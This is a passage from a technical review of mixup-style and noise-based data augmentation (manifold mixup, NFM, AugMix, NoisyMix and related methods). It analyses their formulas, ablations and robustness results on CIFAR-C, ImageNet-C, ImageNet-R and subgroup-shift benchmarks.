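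Under the theorem, the features of each class can still vary freely in $D - d + 1$ dimensions, where $D$ is the number of dimensions in the layer and $d$ is the number of classes. With 512 features and 10 classes, that leaves 503 directions free and flattens only nine. The formula therefore doesn't imply Verma and colleagues' conclusion that most directions will be empty in a wide layer.

They also measured flattening in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each class they computed the singular values of the features, which show how large the features are along each direction. The sum of all singular values except the largest was 78.7 without mixing, 66.9 with mixup and 41.0 with manifold mixup. Some of this drop reflects smaller features overall, since the largest singular value also fell, from 51.7 without mixing to 31.7 with manifold mixup. The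 ratio of the sum to the largest value fell from 1.52 to 1.29 with manifold mixup but rose to 2.00 with mixup. Manifold mixup seems to flatten features, but less than the raw sums suggest, and the theorem doesn't explain how much.

### Accuracy, layers and mixing strength

The table shows Verma and colleagues' test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs. They used a mixing strength of $\alpha = 1$ for mixup and $\alpha = 2$ for manifold mixup.

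| Dataset and network | No mixing | Mixup | Manifold mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.83 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.64 | 2.88 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.01 | 22.11 | 20.34 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 23.55 | 20.53 | 18.35 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 21.72 | 18.89 | 18.04 |

The different mixing strengths account for some of the gap. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 epochs of training, manifold mixup reached 97.00% accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ and 97.23% at $\alpha = 2$, while mixup stayed at about 96.7% at both. Manifold mixup's advantage at $\alpha = 1$ was only a quarter of a point. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, strong mixing hurt both methods. Manifold mixup scored 58.7% at $\alpha = 0.2$ but 48.1% at $\alpha = 2$, below the 55.5% without mixing.

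The set of layers eligible for mixing also affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, mixing only at the input gave 96.73%, and adding the next two mixing points raised this to 97.23%. Every set that left out the input did worse than the input alone. On CIFAR-100, some of these sets did better than the input alone, including the first hidden mixing point by itself (78.72% against 78.15%). Mixing only at the second hidden point gave almost no gain on either dataset. Manifold mixup thus seems to work best as an addition to input mixing, and mixing early in the network matters more than mixing late.

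Verma and colleagues also tested ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 images with distortions that were absent from training. Under random rotations of up to 20 degrees, accuracy was 53.0% without mixing, 56.5% with mixup and 60.1% with manifold mixup, both at $\alpha = 2$. Under the strongest shearing, the figures were 35.7%, 39.7% and 44.3%. Manifold mixup's gains over mixup in these tests are about twice as large as its gain on undistorted images, so they go beyond a general improvement in accuracy. When images were strongly zoomed out, mixup raised accuracy from 19.3% to 42.0% and manifold mixup raised it to 45.3%, but when they were strongly zoomed in, manifold mixup scored 11.5%, below the 12.7% without mixing.

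None of these distortions is among the 15 in CIFAR-100-C, so the results don't show how well manifold mixup works against noise, blur or fog. The method protected networks from a simple one-step adversarial attack but not significantly from stronger multi-step attacks.

### The six steps of NFM

Adding noise to inputs or hidden layers is an older way to make networks less sensitive to small changes. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined it with manifold mixup. Each training step of NFM goes as follows:

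1. Choose a layer $k$ at random from the eligible set $\mathcal{S}$.
2. Run two minibatches, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, through the network as far as layer $k$.
3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ and use it to average both the features and the labels.
4. Multiply the mixed features by random factors close to 1, then add random numbers to them. The labels stay as they are.
5. Continue the forward pass from layer $k$ to the output.
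6. Compute the loss and backpropagate through the whole network, including the layers before $k$.

The features that enter the rest of the network are

$$\tilde{g}_k = (1 + \sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi^{\text{mult}}) \odot \bigl(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')\bigr) + \sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi^{\text{add}}$$

Here $\xi^{\text{mult}}$ and $\xi^{\text{add}}$ are random vectors with mean zero and one entry per feature, and the two $\sigma$ values set the noise levels. Multiplicative noise changes large features more than small ones and leaves zero features unchanged, while additive noise affects all features equally. The network runs without noise after training.

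For example, suppose a layer has two features, with values (2, 0) for a cat and (0, 4) for a dog, and let $\lambda = 0.75$. The mixed features are 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 1.0), and the mixed label is (0.75, 0.25). Multiplying the features by noise factors of (1.1, 0.8) gives (1.65, 0.8), and adding noise of (−0.2, 0.4) then gives (1.45, 1.2). The rest of the network turns these features into probabilities, and the loss compares them with the label of 75% cat and 25% dog. The noise has moved the features towards the dog, but the label still depends only on the mixing weight. NFM therefore trains the network to give the same answer over a region around each mixture.

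NFM becomes manifold mixup when both noise levels are zero. If $\mathcal{S}$ is also restricted to the input, it becomes mixup. Keeping the noise but fixing $\lambda$ at 1 gives noise injection without mixing. Lim and colleagues prove that small noise acts as an extra penalty on the network's gradients.

"Noisy Feature Mixup" illustrates the effect on a toy problem in which the points of two classes form noisy concentric circles. A small network trained on 300 points classified 85.5% of 200 test points correctly without regularisation, 84.5% with mixup, 88.0% with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), 88.5% with manifold mixup and 90.0% with NFM, which also produced the smoothest boundary. With so few test points, a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

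### Noise before or after mixing

Lim and colleagues state that adding noise to the two examples first and mixing them afterwards gives the same result. This is true if both examples receive the same noise. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two feature vectors, $m$ for the multiplicative noise and $n$ for the additive noise. Then

$$\lambda\bigl[(1+m)\odot a + n\bigr] + (1-\lambda)\bigl[(1+m)\odot b + n\bigr] = (1+m)\odot\bigl(\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b\bigr) + n$$

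In the example, the noisy cat is (2.0, 0.4) and the noisy dog is (−0.2, 3.6). Mixing them with the same $\lambda = 0.75$ gives (1.45, 1.2).

If each example gets its own independent noise, the two are no longer equivalent, because the noises partly cancel when averaged. The additive part becomes $\lambda n_1 + (1-\lambda) n_2$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{add}}^2\bigl(\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\bigr)$$

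At $\lambda = 0.75$ this is 62.5% of the original variance, at $\lambda = 0.5$ it is half, and averaged over all mixing weights at $\alpha = 1$ it is two thirds. Independent additive noise would therefore be weakest for the most evenly mixed examples, while NFM as defined adds the same amount to every mixture. Independent multiplicative noise would also shrink if a feature has the same sign in both examples. In the worked example its variance doesn't change, because each feature is zero in one of the two.

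This matters to anyone who reimplements the method by adding noise to images as they load. The original code avoids the problem by mixing first and drawing the noise once. That code appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Noisy Feature Mixup (NFM)* (2021), an open-source software index entry that reproduces the project's instructions.

The code also shows that the noise is usually much weaker than the stated levels. For each minibatch, the program multiplies both levels by random factors from a Beta(2, 5) distribution, whose mean is 0.29. With $\sigma_{\text{add}} = 0.4$, the additive noise has an average standard deviation of about 0.11. With $\sigma_{\text{mult}} = 0.2$, the largest possible change to a feature averages 6%, so the noise in the worked example is unusually strong. The program adds noise at one of four layers, including the input, so about three quarters of the minibatches have noise only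 in their hidden features.

### Accuracy under two kinds of noise

Lim and colleagues tested their networks mainly on images with two types of noise. White noise adds a random Gaussian number of strength $\sigma$ to every value in the image. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a share $\gamma$ of the pixels to the minimum or maximum value, like defective pixels in a camera.

The next table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a wider ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. White noise has $\sigma = 0.3$ and salt-and-pepper noise has $\gamma = 0.1$, the strongest levels in the comparison. Mixup, manifold mixup and NFM use $\alpha = 1$, and NFM uses noise levels of 0.4 (additive) and 0.2 (multiplicative).

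| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | White noise | Salt and pepper | CIFAR-100: clean | White noise | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing, no noise | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 76.9 | 23.5 | 15.1 |
| White noise on inputs | 94.4 | 71.2 | 64.9 | 76.1 | 37.6 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 71.8 | 55.2 | 80.3 | 33.4 | 16.2 |
| CutMix | 96.3 | 32.4 | 54.7 | 77.8 | 13.8 | 24.8 |
| Puzzle Mix | 96.3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 78.6 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
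| Manifold mixup | 95.7 | 67.6 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| NFM | 95.4 | 83.0 | 73.3 | 80.9 | 55.3 | 34.4 |

NFM is by far the most accurate under both kinds of noise. It loses little or no accuracy on clean images, scoring slightly below mixup on CIFAR-10 and slightly above it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with white noise, it gains 26.7 points, close to the sum of the gains from adding noise alone (14.9) and from manifold mixup alone (11.3). On CIFAR-100, manifold mixup alone gains almost nothing under noise, yet NFM gains 31.8 points.

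Manifold mixup itself does worse than mixup under white noise on both datasets. It also has no clear advantage on clean images here, unlike in the experiments by Verma and colleagues. The lower mixing strength may partly explain this difference, since Verma and colleagues found only a small advantage at $\alpha = 1$. It can't be the full explanation, because Lim and colleagues got 79.2% on CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 2$, slightly less than with $\alpha = 1$.

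Some entries in Lim and colleagues' original tables look like copying errors. The CIFAR-10 row for noisy mixup, which mixes and adds noise only at the input, repeats all seven CIFAR-100 figures, including a clean accuracy of 78.9%, far too low for CIFAR-10. The version published at the ICLR conference, *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2022), has the same row, so there is no usable CIFAR-10 result for this method. Mixup's CIFAR-10 accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise is also suspicious, because it exactly matches that of ordinary training at two of the three noise levels.

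The CIFAR-100 results for noisy mixup are at least consistent with the rest. Noisy mixup scores 46.7% under the strongest white noise and 25.9% under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise. NFM scores about nine points higher on both, which suggests that mixing and adding noise in hidden layers as well as at the input helps.

Training length can also change these results. When Puzzle Mix was trained for 1,200 epochs instead of 200, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images rose from 78.6% to 80.3%, but its accuracy under the strongest white noise fell from 22.6% to 6.2%.

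On ImageNet, Lim and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 only once because of the computation required. Under white noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy was 50.1% with ordinary training, 57.5% with manifold mixup and 60.1% with NFM, both at $\alpha = 0.2$. Most of the gain came from mixing rather than from the noise added in training, the reverse of the CIFAR-100 result. Under salt-and-pepper noise of $\gamma = 0.15$, the figures were 45.0%, 49.5% and 52.3%, and NFM with $\alpha = 1$ reached 54.4%. On clean images, NFM was one point more accurate than ordinary training. With one run per method, the differences of two or three points between manifold mixup and NFM are uncertain, and Lim and colleagues did not train a network with noise alone.

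Adding noise during training made the most difference for a small vision transformer that Lim and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. On images with white noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, the model scored 56.7% with ordinary training, 57.7% with mixup and 56.9% with manifold mixup, both at $\alpha = 0.1$. It scored 80.2% with noisy mixup and 84.8% with NFM. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 2 lowered NFM's accuracy on clean images from 91.4% to 88.4%.

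### Training noise that resembles the test

NFM's lead could come from the Gaussian noise it adds during training, because the white noise used at test time is also Gaussian.

An ablation by Lim and colleagues, which switches parts of the method on and off, supports this suspicion to a large extent. On CIFAR-100, noise injection at NFM's usual levels but without any mixing raised accuracy under the strongest white noise from 23.5% to 46.6%. NFM reached 55.3%, so noise without mixing gives nearly three quarters of the gain. Under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise it gives about 70%. (The ablation table labels the strongest white noise 0.5, but the main table reports the same figures for 0.3, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

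Accuracy under noise also rises steadily with the amount of noise in training:

| Additive / multiplicative level | Clean | Strongest white noise | Strongest salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (manifold mixup) | 79.7 | 23.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 21.4 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | 80.9 | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 0.8 / 0.4 | 80.3 | 66.4 | 44.6 |

All four networks used $\alpha = 1$. Going from the lowest noise level to the highest adds 30 points under white noise and loses 0.7 points on clean images. This is a good tradeoff for a user who expects noisy images, but it is weak evidence that robustness to fog or blur would also improve.

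The resemblance between training and test noise doesn't fully explain NFM's robustness. Mixing also contributes, because in the same ablation NFM beats training with noise alone by about nine points under white noise and six under salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise also differs from the Gaussian noise used in training, since it destroys a few pixels completely and leaves the others intact. But both change each pixel independently of its neighbours, so a network that learns to average over neighbouring pixels would cope better with either. The salt-and-pepper results are therefore only a limited test of robustness to new corruptions.

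CIFAR-10-C would be a better test, but Lim and colleagues compare methods on only six corruptions: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, JPEG compression and snow. Four of the six are noise, compared with three of the 15 in the full benchmark. NFM leads on average over the six, and its lead grows with severity. At the middle severity, it is clearly ahead on the four types of noise but only competitive with the other methods on snow.

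This comparison leaves out all four blurs, fog, frost, contrast and pixelation, so NFM's lead in it doesn't establish a lead in corruption accuracy. Erichson and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the NFM paper, later made the NFM loss one part of NoisyMix and tested that method on all 15 corruptions.

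## Combining mixing with image transformations and a consistency loss

NoisyMix combines NFM with two ideas from an older method called AugMix. It randomly transforms each training image and penalises the network when its predictions for the original and transformed versions differ.

### How AugMix alters an image

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, blend several altered versions of a single image. AugMix never combines two different images, so the label stays as it is. The program makes each training image as follows:

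1. Build three chains of one to three operations each, picked at random. The operations include rotating, shifting and shearing the image, reducing its number of colour levels, inverting its bright pixels, and stretching or equalising its range of brightness.
2. Apply each chain $C_i$ to the original image $x$.
3. Average the three results, using random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend this average with the original image, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

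The result is

$$A(x) = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, C_i(x)$$

For example, if $m = 0.4$ and the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. If the original shows a cat, all four blended images show the same cat, so the label is still 100% cat.

Averaging several randomly transformed versions of an image with the original gives a wide variety of images that stay recognisable and fairly close to the original. A long chain of operations can distort an image so much that its label no longer fits, and a network can easily memorise a short, fixed set of distortions.

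Hendrycks and colleagues tried to keep the ImageNet-C corruptions out of training by using no noise or blur and leaving out operations that change contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness. Some overlap remains, because stretching the range of brightness also changes contrast, and averaging an image with shifted copies of itself looks rather like motion blur. AugMix helps ResNet-50 most on these two corruptions, reducing its error relative to AlexNet's from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 84% to 66% on motion blur. But the relative error also falls by 14 or 15 points on each type of noise, which none of the operations resembles.

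### The consistency loss

For every training image, AugMix makes two altered versions and runs all three through the network. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the predicted probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and let $\bar{p}$ be their average. The training loss is

$$L = \ell(p_0, y) + \gamma\,\text{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2), \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

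The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the original image. The second is $\gamma$ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.8 and 0.4 on the altered versions. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.11. The divergence is zero when all three predictions agree and can't exceed log 3, about 1.1, so one badly distorted image can't dominate the loss.

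The consistency term doesn't use the label. A network could reduce it to zero by giving every image the same probabilities, so training also needs the cross-entropy term.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of AugMix, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10-C. The error was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% when each image went through one random chain of transformations. Blending the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement came from the variety of transformations. Averaged over four networks, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.0% with standard training, 23.5% with mixup and 12.5% with AugMix. On CIFAR-100-C the figures were 55.6%, 52.6% and 38.3%.

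Combining AugMix with mixup raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that too much blending can produce images that resemble a class other than the one on their label. NoisyMix's success is somewhat surprising given this result, because it also combines AugMix with the mixing of different examples.

In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) keep the consistency loss but replace one of the two transformed images with an adversarial one. They also apply the cross-entropy term to the adversarial image. They report better robustness on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. However, they change image contrast in both training and the distribution-shift tests, so the tests are weak evidence of robustness to corruptions that are new to the network.

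### The NoisyMix loss, term by term

The loss that Erichson and colleagues minimise has two parts:

$$L_{\text{NoisyMix}} = L_{\text{NFM}} + \gamma L_{\text{stability}}$$

Write $M_{\lambda,\xi}(x, x')$ for the noisy mixture that NFM makes from two examples, with noise $\xi$. The first term is the NFM loss on untransformed images:

$$L_{\text{NFM}} = \mathbb{E}\;\ell\bigl(p(M_{\lambda,\xi}(x,x')),\; \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'\bigr)$$

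The second term compares this mixture with a mixture of the AugMix versions of the same two images:

$$L_{\text{stability}} = \mathbb{E}\;\text{JS}\bigl(p(M_{\lambda,\xi}(x,x')),\; p(M_{\lambda,\xi}(A(x),A(x')))\bigr)$$

For example, suppose the program mixes a cat image and a dog image with a weight of 0.75 on the cat, and adds noise. The first term trains the network to output 75% cat for this mixture. For the second term, the program transforms both images and mixes the results with the same weight and noise. If the network outputs 75% cat for the first mixture and 55% cat for the second, the divergence is 0.022. Only the transformations differ between the two mixtures, so any difference between the predictions comes from them.

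The formula compares two predictions, but Erichson and colleagues compare three in their experiments, as in AugMix. The network therefore processes three times as many images as in ordinary training. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, timed one epoch on CIFAR-100 at 38 seconds with NoisyMix and 18 seconds with ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, the times were 89 and 33 seconds.

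### Results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

The table compares ResNet-50 models using results from Erichson and colleagues. The first six columns give percentage accuracy. The four group columns are averages of their results for single corruptions. The last column is the mean flip rate on ImageNet-P, where lower is better.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Flip rate |
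|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 76.1 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 35.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 58.0 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 46.2 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 54.1 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 37.6 |
| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 28.5 |

NoisyMix beats AugMix by four points on ImageNet-C, but nearly two thirds of this lead comes from the three noise corruptions. Without them, NoisyMix scores 52.4% and AugMix 50.5%. Since only NoisyMix trains with noise, this smaller gap is the better estimate of how the two methods compare on types of corruption they weren't trained on.

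The rest of NoisyMix's lead over AugMix comes almost entirely from weather corruptions, and mixing is probably responsible for it. Mixup alone, the simplest of the three methods, beats AugMix on all four weather corruptions. On fog, Mixup scores 57.5%, NoisyMix 52.9% and AugMix 47.1%. NoisyMix and AugMix are about equal on blur and digital corruptions.

NoisyMix still leads on ImageNet-P when the noise sequences are excluded, with a mean flip rate of 29.7%, compared with 37.2% for AugMix and 57.8% for ordinary training. For example, its flip rate is lower than AugMix's on changes in brightness (34.1% against 46.1%) and on small shifts (20.5% against 26.9%). The adversarially trained network's mean flip rate of 33.3% is also lower than AugMix's, even though it is the least accurate network on ImageNet-C.

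NoisyMix also has the highest accuracy on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, and the lowest calibration error there.

### Results on CIFAR and after fine-tuning

The next table gives Erichson and colleagues' corruption accuracy on the CIFAR benchmarks, in per cent and averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C: ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28x2 | CIFAR-100-C: ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
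| No mixing | 73.8 | 74.9 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| NFM | 83.3 | 82.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| AugMix | 88.8 | 90.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| NoisyMix | 91.2 | 91.8 | 71.0 | 71.9 |

NFM is robust to noise and beats mixup on average across all 15 corruptions, but it loses mixup's advantage over ordinary training on fog and contrast. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on contrast is 76.7% with ordinary training, 88.5% with mixup and 76.2% with NFM. On fog, the figures are 88.4%, 91.2% and 87.1%.

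In all four columns, the worst NoisyMix run beats the best AugMix run. Noise again accounts for much of the difference. Without the three noise corruptions, NoisyMix's lead with ResNet-18 shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.8 on CIFAR-10-C and from 6.4 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C.

When Erichson and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet models on the CIFAR datasets, NoisyMix kept more of its advantage than mixup did. On CIFAR-10-C, it scored 81.8%, against 79.9% for AugMix and 77.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100-C, NoisyMix scored 60.3% and ordinary training 57.1%. (AugMix's result on CIFAR-100-C is unreliable, because its reported average doesn't match its scores on noise and on the other corruptions.)

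NoisyMix's 13-point gain over ordinary training on ImageNet-C shrinks to five points on CIFAR-10-C and three on CIFAR-100-C. Most of the remaining gain is in robustness to noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain is 11.5 points on noise and 2.4 on the other corruptions. A small ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with NoisyMix reaches 91.2%, nearly ten points more than the fine-tuned ResNet-50. To get a robust CIFAR classifier, using NoisyMix on the CIFAR images themselves would work better than relying on a robust starting model.

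### What each part of NoisyMix contributes

Erichson and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28x2 on CIFAR-100 with ten combinations of the method's four parts. "Transformations" here means AugMix images without the consistency loss, and "mixing" means combining the features of different examples.

| Parts used | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 47.4 | – |
| Noise | 79.1 | 49.5 | +2.1 |
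| Mixing | 81.8 | 53.2 | +5.8 |
| Mixing, noise | 80.2 | 58.7 | +11.3 |
| Transformations | 79.1 | 64.0 | +16.6 |
| Transformations, consistency, noise | 80.9 | 66.7 | +19.3 |
| Transformations, consistency | 80.5 | 66.9 | +19.5 |
| Transformations, mixing, noise | 80.4 | 68.6 | +21.2 |
| Transformations, consistency, mixing | 82.1 | 69.3 | +21.9 |
| All four | 81.3 | 71.9 | +24.4 |

Transformations help most, improving accuracy by 16.6 points on their own, more than mixing and noise together. The consistency loss adds 2.9 points when used with transformations alone and 3.3 points when mixing and noise are also used.

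Noise helps more when the network also mixes features. It adds 2.1 points of accuracy to ordinary training, but 5.5 points when features are mixed. With transformations and the consistency loss, adding noise changes accuracy from 66.9% to 66.7%, a difference well within the spread of AugMix's five runs. If features are mixed as well, noise adds 2.6 points.

Mixing also helps more with noise. Adding it to transformations and the consistency loss gains 2.4 points without noise and 5.2 points with noise. Mixing helps in every comparison in the table, unlike in the experiment where adding AugMix to mixup raised the error. The two experiments used different networks and datasets, and NoisyMix also mixes in hidden layers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

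The ablation doesn't show why noise and mixing work better together, and it gives only the average over all 15 corruptions. A gain of 13 points on the three types of noise alone would raise that average by 2.6 points, so the added noise may help only against noise. Mixing without noise also gives the best clean accuracy, 82.1% against 81.3% for the full method, so a user who doesn't expect noisy images might prefer to leave the noise out.

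### Synthetic and stylised training images

When Siedel and colleagues published their results in December 2025, NoisyMix was still the top method for both CIFAR datasets on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Their own method adds synthetic images generated by a diffusion model and gives some of the images the style of randomly chosen paintings, which changes textures but keeps the shapes of objects. It also applies TrivialAugment, a simple scheme of random transformations.

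With 600 epochs of training and the best additions for each dataset, such as noise and randomly erased patches, their Wide-ResNet-28-4 scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. NoisyMix scored 92.8% and 72.8% with the same network and training length. The gap was much larger on the corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, where their method scored 50.2% and NoisyMix scored 41.3%.

The Tiny ImageNet comparison is not quite fair, because the synthetic images came from a generator trained on the full ImageNet, which contains far more photographs. Adding only the synthetic images raised the network's accuracy on clean images from 62.0% to 73.4%. The gains of one to two points on the CIFAR benchmarks are probably closer to the method's own effect.

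Transformations again contributed more than either of the other parts. On a larger set of CIFAR-100 corruptions, accuracy was 48.8% without any of the three parts, 52.0% with synthetic images, 62.3% with repainting, 65.9% with TrivialAugment and 71.6% with all three.

### Newer networks and pretraining

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) compares older and newer models on ImageNet-C. Early in training, its own method, S&D, measures how much the output of each filter in the network's first stage changes when the image is corrupted. It keeps the half that change least and replaces the rest with altered copies of those. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better.

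| Model | Clean accuracy without S&D | mCE without S&D | mCE with S&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern training recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 50.7 |

The modern training recipe, which uses stronger augmentation and better optimisation, lowers ResNet-50's error by twice as much as mixup does. Switching to ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and newer convolutional network, lowers it by another 13 points. The choice of network and recipe now matters more than the choice between mixup and AugMix.

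AugMix also does less well here than in its original paper. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that it lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, while Yang and colleagues find a drop from 76.7% to 72.8%, which leaves AugMix slightly behind mixup. Part of the original gain came from a weaker baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix for longer, at 180 epochs, which may have helped.

Pretraining also makes a large difference. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using Tiny ImageNet for 20 epochs. Without special augmentation, it scored 54.6% on corrupted images, more than their best network trained from scratch. Adding transformations, erasing and noise still raised this to 57.7%, and their full method raised it to 62.0%. The transformer's advantage might be smaller on an unrelated task, because it had already learned from very similar photographs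 in ImageNet.

Better scores on artificial corruptions don't guarantee better results on real images taken in bad weather or darkness. Yang and colleagues also tested S&D on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They tested six networks on both artificially corrupted scenes and real scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. S&D improved all six by 3.0 to 6.3 points on the corrupted scenes. On the real scenes, four changed by 0.3 points or less, one gained 1.6 points and one gained 3.8.

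### What mixing still adds

Mixing doesn't always help when a training recipe already contains enough other variety. When Siedel and colleagues added mixup and CutMix to their method, accuracy on corrupted images fell by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and by about 2.5 points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and clean accuracy also fell. Without their method, the same pair had raised corruption accuracy by three to six points. They tested mixup and CutMix only as a pair, so the drop may be due to CutMix, which did little for corruption accuracy in experiments by Erichson and colleagues. The consistency loss raised accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

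A recipe that doesn't mix different examples can also come close to NoisyMix. In the same experiments, one such recipe combined TrivialAugment, random erasing and noise in patches of the image, using types of noise that the benchmark doesn't contain. It scored 71.2% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 72.4% for NoisyMix, and the gap was about half a point on CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet. The recipe needs neither pairs of images nor a consistency loss, so it processes only a third as many images per epoch as NoisyMix.

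Mixing still helps in recipes that combine fewer methods. Adding NFM to TrivialAugment raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100-C and from 87.1% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10-C, though some of this gain may come from NFM's noise. In figures from Yang and colleagues, mixup lowers ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by 5.0 points without S&D and by 4.3 points with it, so the benefits of the two methods barely overlap.

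Mixing is still part of standard practice. Siedel and colleagues note that the best image classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, are trained with mixup, CutMix, TrivialAugment and random erasing together. It is still unclear how much mixup contributes to the robustness of such models, because Yang and colleagues report only the total gain from the modern training recipe.

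## Changes of style, domain and subgroup

Corruptions such as fog or JPEG compression damage an image but leave its content alone. Test data can also differ from the training data without any damage:

- **Style.** The test images show familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a dog instead of a photograph.
- **Domain.** The test data come from a source that is absent from training, such as another hospital or another camera.
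- **Subgroup proportions.** Every kind of test image occurs in training, but in different proportions. This causes most trouble when a misleading cue correlates with the label. If most waterbirds in the training set stand in front of water, a network may learn to recognise water and then misclassify waterbirds on land.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the training data as a mixture of domains, $P^{tr} = \sum_d r_d^{tr} P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain $d$ and $r_d^{tr}$ is its share of the training set. In a domain shift, the test domains don't appear in the training set. In a subgroup shift, the test domains all appear in the training set, but in different proportions.

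High average accuracy can hide low accuracy on a subgroup. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, ordinary training reaches 97.0% accuracy on average but only 63.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all combinations of domain and label.

### Accuracy on artistic renditions

ImageNet-R tests a change of style. The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-50 models from Erichson and colleagues.

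| Training | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 78.6 | 34.8 |
| No mixing | 76.1 | 36.2 |
| Adversarial training | 63.9 | 38.9 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6 | 39.0 |
| Puzzle Mix | 78.7 | 39.5 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 39.6 |
| Manifold mixup | 76.7 | 39.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 41.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 74.9 | 41.5 |
| NoisyMix | 77.6 | 45.7 |

AutoAugment searches automatically for a good set of image transformations, and Stylized ImageNet repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks.

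On renditions, mixup gains 3.4 points over ordinary training, about half its gain on ImageNet-C. Mixup, manifold mixup and Puzzle Mix score within 0.2 points of each other, so mixing hidden features or choosing regions by saliency makes no real difference. CutMix is the only method that scores below ordinary training. Renditions change an object's texture, so CutMix may do worse because it teaches a network to rely on texture. In contrast to CutMix, adversarial training gains 2.7 points on renditions but loses 12 on clean photographs.

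On ImageNet-R, NoisyMix beats AugMix by 4.7 points. ImageNet-R has no added noise, so this lead can't come from test images that resemble NoisyMix's training noise, as much of its lead on ImageNet-C could. Differences in training schedule may still account for some of the ImageNet-R lead.

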